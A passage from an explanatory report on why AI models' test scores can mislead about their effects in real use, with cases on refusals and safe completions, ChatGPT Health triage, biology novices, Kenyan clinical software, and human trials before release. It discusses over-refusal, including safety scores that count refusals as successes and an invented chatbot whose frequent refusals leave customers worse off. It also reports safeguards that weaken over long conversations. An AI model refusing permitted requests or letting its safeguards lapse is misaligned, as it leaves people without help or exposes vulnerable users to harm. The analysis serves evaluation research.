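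Both findings support refusing. If many people do not look for a substitute, *s* is well below 100%. If the substitutes are less dangerous, h(alternative) is below h(answer), and refusing is safer whatever the value of *s*, as long as giving up is also safer than getting the answer. The argument that people will just find the answer elsewhere is therefore weak for this kind of request. Suicidal crises are often short, so a delay alone can save a life.

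This evidence is stronger in one respect than anything available on chatbots, because it concerns deaths rather than opinions or clicks. But it is about access to physical means, while a refusal withholds only one copy of some information. Another copy is usually easier to find than another physical means, so the share of people who go elsewhere could be higher.

The research also supports withholding dangerous information, but not withdrawing from the user. A chatbot can refuse a request and still keep talking, ask whether the user is safe and help them reach someone. The complaints that Siddals and colleagues heard were about being turned away while in distress, not about being denied dangerous information.

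### OpenAI's move to safe completions

Until GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI trained its models either to answer a request fully or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan and colleagues show how easily this went wrong. They sent OpenAI's o3 two requests for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise but refused the other, which was slightly more suggestive of harm.

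In *safe completion*, training judges the reply and not the request. The model learns to choose between a full answer, a general answer without the dangerous details, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safer. It then practises on sensitive requests and earns a reward for each reply:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A detailed answer that seriously breaks the policy gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A curt refusal might get 1 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.1. A safe general answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6. The reward therefore favors answers that are as helpful as possible within the policy. Under a simple refusal test, the last two replies would score the same.

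A reply can also count as helpful if it serves the user's underlying goals without doing what they asked. When GPT-5 got the first fireworks request, it declined to give the figures, pointed to safety standards and manufacturers' data, and offered to draft a list of questions for a supplier.

OpenAI tested safe completions on about 9,000 sensitive requests from real ChatGPT traffic, with four replies to each. GPT-5 Thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, and its remaining mistakes were less severe. The two models differ in many ways besides safety training, so Yuan and colleagues also trained two models that differed only in safety training. The one trained with safe completions was more helpful. It was also safer on requests that could have a harmless or a harmful purpose, and about equally safe on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. This is good evidence that the training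 itself improved the replies.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on replacing bare refusals with explanations and safer alternatives. Its own method keeps the decision to refuse but changes what the refusal contains.

All these results are still scores for replies. OpenAI's graders judged whether an alternative was constructive, not whether anybody used it. Safe completions could reduce harm by giving people less reason to go elsewhere, but they also give some information to people who would otherwise have got none. In the basic example, suppose half of refused users go elsewhere, so refusing harms 2.5% of them. Suppose also that a partial answer harms 1% of those who settle for it, and that only a fifth go elsewhere. The total harmed is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%, which is lower than for either refusing or answering in full. If two-fifths went elsewhere, the total would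 be 2.6%, slightly higher than for refusing.

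## Cases where tests suggested more danger than use showed

A model-level test can also make a system look more dangerous than it is. It may prevent a chatbot from asking its usual questions, or measure a system's performance alone when the system is meant to check a person's work. The best-known example is a dispute about ChatGPT Health, but neither side observed any patients, so the dispute is about test formats.

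### The ChatGPT Health dispute

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) began testing it for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They used 60 short cases written by clinicians and ran each one 16 times, varying details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to answer each of the 960 messages with one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, or D for going to the emergency department now. The researchers told it to use only the information in the message and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question first.

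Researchers reported that ChatGPT Health *under-triaged* 52% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It also recommended a doctor or a hospital in 65% of responses about problems that needed only home care. The 52% figure spread widely, and *CARE-Bench*, a benchmark published in August 2026, still cites it as evidence that a current product judges urgency poorly.

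However, the figure comes from only two conditions: worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood.

| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 32 | 28 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 128 | 0 |

The 52% figure is based on 33 of the first 64 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues added the four conditions in the last row after a peer reviewer questioned how few emergencies they had tested. Across all six conditions, the rate is 33 of 192, or 17%. Both rates depend on which conditions the researchers chose, so neither is a reliable estimate for real emergencies. The same reviewer pointed out that the 16 variations had little effect on the answers, so the 960 responses amount to far fewer separate tests.

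The reviewer also thought the messages were unlike anything a real patient would write, and suggested letting the chatbot answer in its own words. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that their tidy descriptions were the best case, so the public's incomplete messages were unlikely to produce better results. OpenAI told Pulse Today that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product.

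Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026), in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested whether the format mattered. In the first version of their paper, from March, they gave 17 cases of their own to five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models chose the right level of care in 63.6% of responses with exam-style instructions, and in 70.1% with messages in everyday language and free answers. On the asthma case, three of the models recommended emergency care in at most 24% of runs when they had to answer with a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. The researchers concluded that the test format could cause failures that the models would not otherwise make.

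The October version adds a fuller replication and has a milder conclusion. The researchers gave six models the 60 cases from the original test, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the answer separately.

| Right level of care | Must give a letter | Answers freely |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Everyday wording, same facts | 84.4% | 78.7% |

This time, accuracy was about three points lower with everyday messages and free-form answers than on the original test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues now say their earlier claim that natural interaction rescues triage does not hold in general. They still conclude that measured accuracy depends on the format, but they no longer attribute the failures to format rather than capability.

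The format had the largest effect on the four asthma and ketoacidosis cases behind the 52%. The six models under-triaged these cases in 17% of responses to the original test, in 50% when they answered everyday messages freely, and in 21% when they had to answer the same everyday messages with a letter.

Every under-triaged free-text answer counted as a C, but many of them told the patient to be seen that same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, their blood sugar was high. Two language models judged the answers and had to fit this advice into one of the four letters. The researchers also compared separate replies instead of scoring the same reply in two ways, so the tested models may have given different advice when they had to choose a letter.

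A doctor audited 23 of the answers, chosen to include difficult cases, and rated 20 as safe. The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient needed the emergency department. If that view is right, most of the original 33 errors were not errors, but it is only one doctor's opinion.

Three-fifths of the free answers gave advice that depended on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A real patient could have replied, but both studies scored the first answer as if it were final. Fraile Navarro and colleagues think the most important missing experiment is a test with scripted patient replies.

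They also could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they tested general models. According to the log kept by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model. Some of the difference between the two studies' results may therefore come from the models.

The replication gives good reason not to treat 52% as the risk to real users, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. Patients may leave out facts that all these test messages contained, as many people did in Bean's trial. Another of Ramaswamy's findings has little to do with whether the model answered with a letter or in its own words. In one case about suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis message in all 16 conversations when the patient gave only symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included test results.

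### Biology novices with and without chatbots

A high score on a test of dangerous knowledge suggests that a model is more dangerous. Leading models outperform experts on several biology tests, which has raised concern that they could help a novice cause harm. But those tests don't measure whether a novice can use the answers in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked independently on five tasks that stood in for skills with both beneficial and harmful uses. The control group of 76 people could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff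 who assessed the work did not know who had used AI.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). This null result is reassuring because test scores had suggested that the models would help.

Other results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though the clearest difference, 68.8% against 55.3%, narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so the models could have lowered people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

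The trial was too small to settle this, because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they saw in the control group, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The models were least useful when a task needed specific technical details, which they often got wrong. Novices may lack the knowledge to notice such mistakes or to ask a better question. People with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI came to think it helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

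Even a larger trial with the same result would not set an upper limit on what later models can do. Participants mostly used models released by June 2025. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, near the end of the trial, and developers have since released much stronger models. Better models could also get fewer technical details wrong, and people may become more skilled at getting useful answers.

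Small improvements can also compound when success requires several steps. If a novice has a 40% chance of completing each step of a three-step project, the chance of completing all three is 0.4³ = 6.4%. If a better model raises each chance by half, to 60%, the chance of finishing more than triples, to 0.6³ = 21.6%. Completion rates can therefore stay very low for some time as models improve, then rise quickly.

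Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial tested novices, and a more skilled person might get more from the same models. But the researchers supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a novice acting alone would have to obtain. The trial's funders included Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body. Each had a representative on the advisory board, but the funders had no authority over the design.

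### An imperfect system as a second check

A test can also exaggerate danger by treating a system as the only safeguard. Zhou and colleagues, who built the LabSafety Bench test, concluded that current models were unsafe for laboratories because none identified more than 70% of hazards. Radpour replied in February 2026 that a mediocre tool can still be useful. That argument depends on how often the system would catch hazards that the researcher misses.

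Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 hazards over a year, and a researcher misses 20% of them while a system misses 30%. If their misses are independent, the system misses 30% of the researcher's 200, so both miss 60 hazards (6%). A system that detects only 70% of hazards would therefore catch 140 of the 200 that the researcher misses. Radpour argues that the benefit is greatest when people are tired, since software performs as well at the end of a night shift as at the start.

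But people and systems often miss the same things. An unlabelled bottle may give both of them too little to go on. If *p* and *q* are the two miss rates and *r* is the correlation between the misses, then

share missed by both = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

With *p* = 0.20 and *q* = 0.30, this is about 0.06 + 0.183*r*.

| Correlation (*r*) | Share of the researcher's misses that the system also misses | Hazards both miss, out of 1,000 |
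|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 60 |
| 0.22 | 50% | 100 |
| 0.55 | 80% | 160 |
| 0.76, the highest possible here | 100% | 200 |

The system would score 70% in every row, but it would prevent most of the researcher's misses in the top row and none in the bottom row. To tell these cases apart, testers would have to test people and the system on the same hazards and record which ones each misses.

Correlated misses can't make the laboratory less safe on their own, but they leave less room for carelessness. If the researcher acts on every warning, only the 300 hazards that the system misses can go unnoticed, and the laboratory is safer than before as long as the researcher spots more than 100 of them. An attentive researcher would spot 240 if the misses were independent, so attention could fall a long way before the benefit disappeared. With a correlation of 0.55, that researcher would spot only 140,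 and a fairly small loss of attention would cancel the benefit.

Radpour treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. That is reasonable only if false alarms are fairly rare, and with the early mammography software they were not. The newer software in MASAI did not increase the rate of false alarms.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Two studies in Kenya tested a language model as a second check in everyday care. Penda Health runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have less training than doctors. Penda's AI Consult software reads clinicians' notes as they type and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red alert but can keep their original decision.

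The software Penda's clinicians used ran on GPT-4o, one of the models that failed to help the public in Bean's trial. OpenAI reports that its later model o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, the company's own test of health conversations.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians whom Penda had randomly assigned to work with AI Consult with colleagues at the same clinics assigned to work without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis and reporting, and several of its employees were co-authors. Independent doctors reviewed a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the software. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult, or one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14.

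In the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts left almost as many serious problems uncorrected as those who did not. The effect grew after Penda coached its staff, discussed real examples with them and showed each clinician how they compared with their colleagues. Some of the measured improvement may also reflect better notes rather than better care, because the reviewers judged visits from written records and AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in those records.

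A later trial tested the same tool with patients' health as the main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without it. The Gates Foundation funded the trial, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Three Penda employees co-wrote both studies.

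| | Korom and colleagues | Agweyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Diagnosis | 16% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate diagnosis 1.74 times as high |
| Treatment | 13% fewer errors | Odds of an appropriate plan 1.71 times as high |
| Patients who did badly, with AI Consult | 3.8% not feeling better | 2.2% treatment failure |
| Patients who did badly, without it | 4.3% not feeling better | 2.0% treatment failure |

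Neither difference in patients' health was statistically significant. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, treatment failed for 102 patients with AI Consult and 94 without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures and doesn't mention that the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI Consult. A co-author told the station that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference, because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

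Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts from AI Consult and rated the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and rejected it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinicians' response to the alert unjustified in 72% of cases. Clinicians therefore probably lost more by relying on AI Consult too little than by relying on it too much. The same was true of the physicians who used CORA.

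Neither study found a patient harmed by the software's advice, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that their trial was too small to rule out rare, serious harm.

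## What the cases share and how to read a model-level score

Each row in the table below gives one outcome measured against one comparator, because changing either can change the grade.

| Case | Model-level test | Comparator | Result in use | Grade | Likely mechanism | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public naming conditions (Bean) | Chatbots named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases | Usual sources, mostly web searches | Under 34.5% named one, against about 48% | Reversal | Failed communication | Strong for 2024 models: large randomised trial |
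| Public choosing care (Bean) | Right in 56% of cases | Usual sources | About 43% right in every group | Null result | Failed communication | Fair: same trial, but it could miss a small gain |
| Early mammography software (Fenton) | Did well on selected images | Readings without it | Accuracy score of 0.871, against 0.919 | Reversal | False alarms | Fair: large but not randomised, and later studies found less harm |
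| Dermatology questions (Chanda) | CORA right in 87.5% of decisions | Physicians' own first answers | 82.6% right, against 70.8% | Shortfall | Too little reliance | Fair: 46 physicians, no control group |
| Written cases with GPT-4 (Goh) | Scored 92% | Conventional resources | 76%, against 74% | Null result | Possibly unfamiliarity with the tool | Fair: randomised, but a later trial with a set workflow found a benefit |
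| Programming with Codex (Perry) | Weaknesses in about 40% of a similar tool's programs | No assistant | Less secure on four of five tasks | None, as the test already looked bad | Overtrust | Weak: 47 people |
| Judging headlines (DeVerna) | ChatGPT identified 90% of false ones | No AI | Discernment 4.5 points lower, possibly by chance | Null result | Vague or wrong verdicts | Fair: large trial, but only 40 headlines and an old model |
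| Recruiters (Dell'Acqua) | Software 85% accurate | Software 75% accurate | 74.4% right, against 75.4% | Null result | Less care | Weak: one score hints at a reversal |
| Updated assistant in a sorting game (Bansal) | Accuracy rose from 80% to 85% | No update | Players earned less | Reversal | Errors moved to cases players trusted | Clear, but from an artificial game |
| Eye screening in Thailand (Beede) | Over 90% accurate | None | Over a fifth of photographs rejected | Unknown | Rejected patients had to travel | Weak: field observation |
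| Biology novices (Hong) | Models beat experts on knowledge tests | Internet without AI | 5.2% finished, against 6.6% | Safer than tested | Wrong technical details | Fair: randomised, but very few people finished |
| AI Consult in Kenya (Korom) | GPT-4o scored half as high as a later model | Clinicians without it | 16% fewer diagnostic errors | Safer than tested | Second check on a clinician | Fair: large trial, but no clear gain in patients' health |

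Three of the twelve results are reversals, and only Bean's involves chatbots of the kind that the public uses.

In most of these cases, users could not easily see when the model was wrong. A flawed folder check runs normally, and a wrong diagnosis can sound as plausible as a right one. Users also rarely learned how their decisions turned out, except in the sorting game.

In Bean's trial and the Thai clinics, users also controlled what the system received, which was a description of symptoms in the trial and a photograph in the clinics. A reversal can also occur when users don't control the input. Mammograms went straight into the early detection software, and radiologists still did worse because of its false marks.

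The cases differ most in the kind of mistake users made. People who checked claims with ChatGPT's explanations accepted too many wrong verdicts, while the dermatologists and the Kenyan clinicians probably lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Telling all users to be more sceptical would help the people checking claims but could make the clinicians' decisions worse. Studies are therefore more useful when they separately measure how often users accept right advice and how often they reject wrong advice than when they report a single figure for trust.

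### How often people do worse with AI

The table can't show how common reversals are, because surprising results attract more attention than ordinary ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gives a better idea by pooling 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers.

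Both analyses use Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis, generative AI only |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

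On average, people did better with AI than without it, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The 2024 analysis included 315 comparisons of decision-making accuracy. People with AI did worse than the better of the two in 175 of them, or 56%.

People using an AI can fall short of the better of the two and still do better than they would alone. In one experiment in the 2024 analysis, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and people with the AI 69%. That counts as a shortfall because people with the AI scored four points below the AI alone, although they scored 14 points above people without it. News reports can easily turn this finding into the false claim that AI makes people worse more than half the time. When the same researchers used photographs of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

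The bird result fits a wider pattern. People and AI together usually did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = +0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The 2024 analysis also reports how much the effects varied, which allows a rough estimate of how often people did worse with AI than without it. In the 249 comparisons where the AI alone beat people alone, the average gain from using AI was 0.73, and the true effects had a standard deviation of about 0.56. If those effects follow a bell curve, about 10% of them are below zero. These are reversals, because the AI did better than people on its own but made their results worse when they used it. In the 121 comparisons where people alone were better, the same calculation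 gives about 29%.

The bell curve is an assumption, but it seems to work reasonably well here. For the stricter comparison, it predicts that people with AI do worse than the better of the two 58% of the time, close to the 56% counted. The 10% could still be too low, because both analyses found signs that small studies reported larger benefits over people alone, which can happen when disappointing results stay unpublished. Experiments may also differ from everyday use in the tasks, the people and how hard they try.

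The stricter standard is also demanding, because researchers identify the better of the two after seeing both results, and luck will sometimes have raised the winner's score. Average accuracy also treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that keeping people involved may be worthwhile even if it lowers accuracy, as long as they prevent rare and very serious errors.

Language-model agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 83% to 90% of the decisions about which papers to include, and found no wrong numbers in the data extracted from the 30 papers it checked. The researchers did only small checks themselves, and they warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes.

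Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Most published experiments on generative AI can therefore show whether it helped people, but not how much of its ability people failed to use. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians with a model did not always outperform the model alone, and called the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

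### Five questions to ask about a published score

1. What does the number count? Many safety scores count a refusal as a success, which flatters a cautious model. Many also count a trivial mistake and a deadly one equally, which can favour either model.

2. Who supplies the input? If the testers wrote complete, tidy cases, the score is probably better than users will get, because users leave things out. If the instructions stopped the model from asking questions or answering in its own words, the score may be too low.

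3. Who can catch an error? A test with no user counts every error as if it did harm, so it overstates the danger wherever somebody checks. It can also rank two models wrongly if the users of the more accurate one check less.

4. What would users do otherwise? The score leaves this out, which can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is in use.

5. Which way does each omission push the result? If all of them make the model look safer than it is, the score is a best case. If they push in opposite directions, the score may not even show which of two models is safer, and the reader needs more numbers.

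### The questions applied to two invented chatbots

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants a chatbot that tells customers whether two medicines are safe together. Two companies, Ash and Birch, publish their chatbots' results on the same 1,000 written questions, each of which lists every medicine the customer takes. A reply is wrong if it calls a dangerous combination safe.

| | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|
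| Replies rated safe | 96% | 98.5% |
| Refusals, counted as safe | 2% | 20% |

Birch looks better than Ash because it gave 15 wrong replies and Ash gave 40. Part of its lead comes from refusing more often, but it was also wrong less often on the questions it answered (15 of 800, or 1.9%, against 40 of 980, or 4.1%).

The written questions leave nothing out, but customers forget to mention medicines. Suppose a small trial in the shops finds that Ash asks what else the customer takes and Birch doesn't. With real messages, Ash's wrong replies rise to 60 in 1,000 and Birch's to 50. Ash also lists the medicines it has considered, so its customers notice a third of its wrong replies, while Birch's customers notice a fifth. That leaves 40 unnoticed wrong replies in 1,000 for each chatbot.

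The result then depends on what customers do when the model refuses to answer. Suppose half of them ask the pharmacist, who is always right, and the other half guess, each with a 10% chance of taking a dangerous combination.

| Per 1,000 customers | No chatbot | Ash | Birch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers with no chatbot answer | 1,000 | 20 | 200 |
| Wrong replies that get through | 0 | 40 | 40 |
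| Dangerous guesses | 50 | 1 | 10 |
| Dangerous combinations taken | 50 | 41 | 50 |

This is a reversal because Birch had the better safety score, but its customers take dangerous combinations more often than Ash's do. Compared with no chatbot, Birch has no detectable effect and Ash has a modest benefit.

Both the ranking and the case for having a chatbot at all are sensitive to the assumptions. If Birch's customers noticed more than 38% of its errors, Birch would be safer than Ash. Ash does better than no chatbot only if more than about 41% of customers would otherwise guess. If everybody would otherwise ask the pharmacist, both chatbots make the shops more dangerous. So before paying for a better model, the chain should find out how many of its customers already ask at the counter.

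### Tests of long conversations

Most published scores measure single replies, but a conversation can run to hundreds of messages. Suppose a chatbot handles each sensitive message safely 99% of the time. If failures are independent, a conversation with 100 such messages has a 37% chance of having no failures (0.99¹⁰⁰).

Failures may also become more likely as a conversation goes on, which a test of only opening messages would miss. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

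OpenAI has since built longer tests. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI also tested dangers that become clear only across several conversations, using short notes on earlier warning signs. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a reader can't tell how many unsafe responses remain.

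A model's score can depend on which conversations are used to test it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had earlier considered an updated GPT-5 over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. A 95% rate can't rise by half, so the later test that reported such a rise must have used harder conversations, a different model or a different measure.

Multi-turn tests are worth running because they can reveal failures that single-turn tests cannot, and they require only slightly more resources. But they still score only the model's replies, so they don't show whether the person in distress called the hotline.

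### Simulated users and records of real use

In long tests, another model often plays the user. OpenAI says it now simulates long conversations about mental health. Simulation lets researchers study situations they could not ethically create with real people, and repeat them thousands of times.

Simulating users is a good way to find failures but a poor way to estimate how often they happen, as the simulated patients in Bean's trial showed. Ibrahim and colleagues accept simulation as a substitute only if it captures how a conversation develops and researchers have checked its results against real users. They also note that an experiment with people can be as limited as an ordinary benchmark if participants see only a single reply.

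Records of real conversations avoid the problem of unrealistic users, and there are enough of them to include rare events. OpenAI reports improvements in real ChatGPT traffic as well as in its tests, and estimates that responses fell short of its standards 65% to 80% less often across several areas of mental health. Few outsiders can check these figures, because companies keep most of these records private.

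The records also don't show what happens after the user closes the app. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how researchers addressed this by combining an analysis of ChatGPT conversations with repeated surveys of the same users. Even then, monitoring can reveal a harm only after it has reached users, so it can't replace testing before release.

### How large a human trial needs to be

A trial with people can measure decisions directly, but it has to be large enough. Suppose 44% of people choose the right level of care without a chatbot, and researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 38% with one. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The usual formula for the number of decisions in each group is

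*n* = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and the 0.842 to the 80% chance. With *p*₁ = 0.44 and *p*₂ = 0.38, this gives 7.85 × (0.2464 + 0.2356) ÷ 0.0036, or about 1,051 decisions in each group. A trial with 600 in each group, like Bean's, would have only about a 56% chance of detecting the fall.

If each person makes two decisions, the trial needs fewer people, but still more than half as many. Somebody who gets one case right is more likely to get the next one right, so the second decision adds less information. With a correlation of 0.2 between the two, each group needs 1,051 × 1.2 = 1,261 decisions, or about 631 people. Paying each participant £2.25, as Bean and colleagues did, would cost about £2,840 for both groups. Staff, recruitment and analysis would cost more, but a large developer could easily afford a trial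 of this size.

Detecting a fall half as large would take about four times as many decisions. Adding participants can't make up for having too few scenarios. A trial with only ten medical cases may estimate the result precisely for those ten but poorly for other patients.

Before a release, a developer usually needs to rule out harm. A small trial that finds no significant difference doesn't do this, because it may have missed one. If a chatbot makes no difference to accuracy, researchers would need about 1,075 decisions in each group to show that it lowers accuracy by less than six points. The MASAI trial of mammography software likewise set a limit on how much interval cancers could increase.

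These numbers apply to decisions that people often get wrong. Rare injuries and deaths need far larger studies, as rare treatment failures did in the second Kenyan trial. A trial before release can test the decisions that lead to such harm, but detecting the harm itself requires monitoring after release.

### Whether to require human tests before release

Bean and colleagues recommend testing chatbots with human users before public release in healthcare. The usual objections are that trials are slow, that developers replace models within months, and that model-level tests already screen models cheaply.

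The first objection is weaker than it looks. Bean and colleagues collected their data within three months, and most of the delay came from analysis and publication. A company testing its own product would not have to wait for a journal.

A more serious problem is that models are replaced quickly. GPT-5 became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, according to OpenAI, and by May 2026 the default was GPT-5.5 Instant. A trial of the older model would be poor evidence about the newer one's error rate, but it might be better evidence about how people describe their problems and check answers, since people change more slowly than models. The two meta-analyses support this, because they found similar losses in almost entirely separate sets of studies, one of which mostly covered older kinds of AI.

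Model-level tests are useful mainly for screening out models. A model that gets complete cases wrong will rarely do better with the fragments that users type, although it may still be useful as a second check on a competent person. A high score is a reason to run a human trial. Developers could reasonably test every new version without users, and run a human trial when the product reaches a new group of users, is used for a riskier task or changes how it presents answers.

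### What medical-device regulators ask for

Makers of medical devices already test how people use their products. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) recommends that companies identify every *critical task*, meaning one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or not at all. They should then watch representative users carry out those tasks with the final design in realistic conditions. The test should include at least 15 people from each distinct group of users, with patients and professionals counted as separate groups. The company's own employees should not normally take part.

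Two of the recommendations would be especially relevant to chatbots. The FDA tells companies to judge possible use errors mainly by how severe the harm could be, because the probability of these errors is very hard to estimate and many are discovered only by watching people use the device. If users make serious errors in the test, a company that responds with a better warning or more training has to provide new data showing that the change works.

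Fifteen people are enough to find common problems but not to measure a change in outcomes. If a design flaw affects one user in five, a test with 15 people has a 96% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.8¹⁵). For a flaw that affects one user in twenty, the chance is 54%. A test of this size could not detect a fall from 44% to 38% in correct decisions. The FDA's test therefore complements a trial like Bean's but could not replace it.

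The guidance is not legally binding, and it applies to products that companies market as medical devices. It normally doesn't cover a general chatbot that people ask about a headache. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, says a 2026 update left the FDA's core expectations unchanged.

A separate guidance document, which the FDA (2026) finalised on May 29 and put into effect on August 1, explains when companies should send the agency their results. According to *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (Lenz, 2026), a company changing an existing device may need to submit only a short summary if the change doesn't affect users, their training or how they operate the device. If a device has no critical tasks, the company needs to explain why. Other devices may need a full report that includes user tests, depending on how complex the device is to operate, how safely people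 have used similar designs and how well existing protections work. Lenz expects FDA reviewers to ask for user-test results even in some cases where the guidance doesn't call for them.

The FDA also has draft guidance, dated January 2025, specifically for devices that contain AI. An FDA agenda lists it among the documents still to be finalized. Henry and Forton (2026) describe its advice on risks in use, testing with users, and how well people and AI work as a team.

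Device regulation also has a partial answer to the problem of changing models. A company can agree with the FDA in advance on which changes it may make to a device and how well the changed device must perform. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the company can then make those changes to an approved device without a new application, as long as the device remains safe and effective. Chatbot developers could do something similar by running one human trial and agreeing which later changes would require another. The plan would have to cover more than overall accuracy, because the harmful update in the sorting game would have passed any test that only compared the new assistant's accuracy with the old one's.
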